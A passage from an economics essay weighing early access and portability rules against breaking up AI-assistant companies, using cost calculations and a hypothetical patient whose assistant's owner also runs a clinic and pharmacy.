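The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes the opposite view and warns that if rules come late, companies will already be entrenched. Its European branch welcomed the cloud decision in *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*. Scott Morton also favours early action. She points out that authorities spent more than a decade trying, largely without success, to restrain Google in search, and that a leading assistant can improve by learning from its users while rivals are shut out.

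A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an early access rule costs each user $4 a year in delayed features for three years, or $12. Without the rule, one assistant may become entrenched, costing each user $30 a year for the seven years it takes to win a case, or $210. If the rule always prevented entrenchment, it would be worth having when the chance of entrenchment was above 12/210, or about 6 percent. If it worked only one time in four, the chance would have to be above about 23 percent.

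The case for acting early therefore depends on how likely a monopoly is, whether the remedy works, and whether a government can undo a mistake. A regulator can withdraw an access rule in a year or two, but it can't easily reunite a company it has broken up. This favours trying access and portability rules early and reserving separation for companies that continue to exclude rivals. ICLE itself accepts that waiting too long may let new gatekeepers become entrenched.

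### The medical visit under two packages

Suppose a patient uses an assistant whose company also owns a clinic and a pharmacy. Under the first package, the company keeps both but has to list outside clinics, let other assistants book appointments at its own clinic, and help users move their memory and permissions to another assistant. Under the second, it has to sell the clinic and the pharmacy but has no other new duties.

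Open access preserves most of the savings. The company can still pass the patient's history from one stage to the next and set one price for the whole visit, and competition from outside clinics could lower that price. If portability cut the cost of switching from $60 to $15, the most the company could charge a user for staying would fall from $5 to $1.25 a month.

But the company could still profit from steering users to its own clinic, because it would earn $60 from a visit there and only $20 from an outside booking, as in the earlier example. It could no longer hide other clinics, but it could describe its own more favorably. The clinic's doctor and pharmacist might also still work from the same incomplete allergy list.

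Separation removes the $60. Suppose an outside clinic chain then offers the assistant's operator $30 per patient, while other clinics pay $20. Hiding the other clinics is profitable only if more than two thirds of their patients would move to the chain, compared with one third before separation. The incentive to hide them is weaker, but it disappears only if every clinic pays the same fee. Separation also gives the pharmacist an employer with no stake in the clinic's prescriptions, but the pharmacist may still rely on the clinic's records.

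However, the total price in the earlier example would rise from 50 to 66.7 if the assistant and the clinic each had market power and set their own margins. They could avoid this by agreeing on a flat monthly fee. The patient might have to explain the cough again if the separated companies stopped sharing information, and leaving the assistant would still cost $60.

| Effect on the patient | Open access with portability | Separate ownership |
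|---|---|---|
| One price for the visit | Kept | May give way to two margins |
| History passed between stages | Kept, and open to other assistants | Needs a contract or shared standard |
| Steering to the owner's clinic | Still profitable | Gone, but commissions can replace it |
| Cost of leaving the assistant | Much lower | Unchanged |
| Shared mistakes in records | Remain, and may spread when data moves | Remain if everyone uses the same records |

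Open access seems the better first step in a city, where the patient has several clinics to choose from. In a rural area with one clinic, a longer list of options adds little, and separation could leave two companies with market power instead of one. A limit on fees and a staffed phone line would probably help that patient more than either open access or separation.
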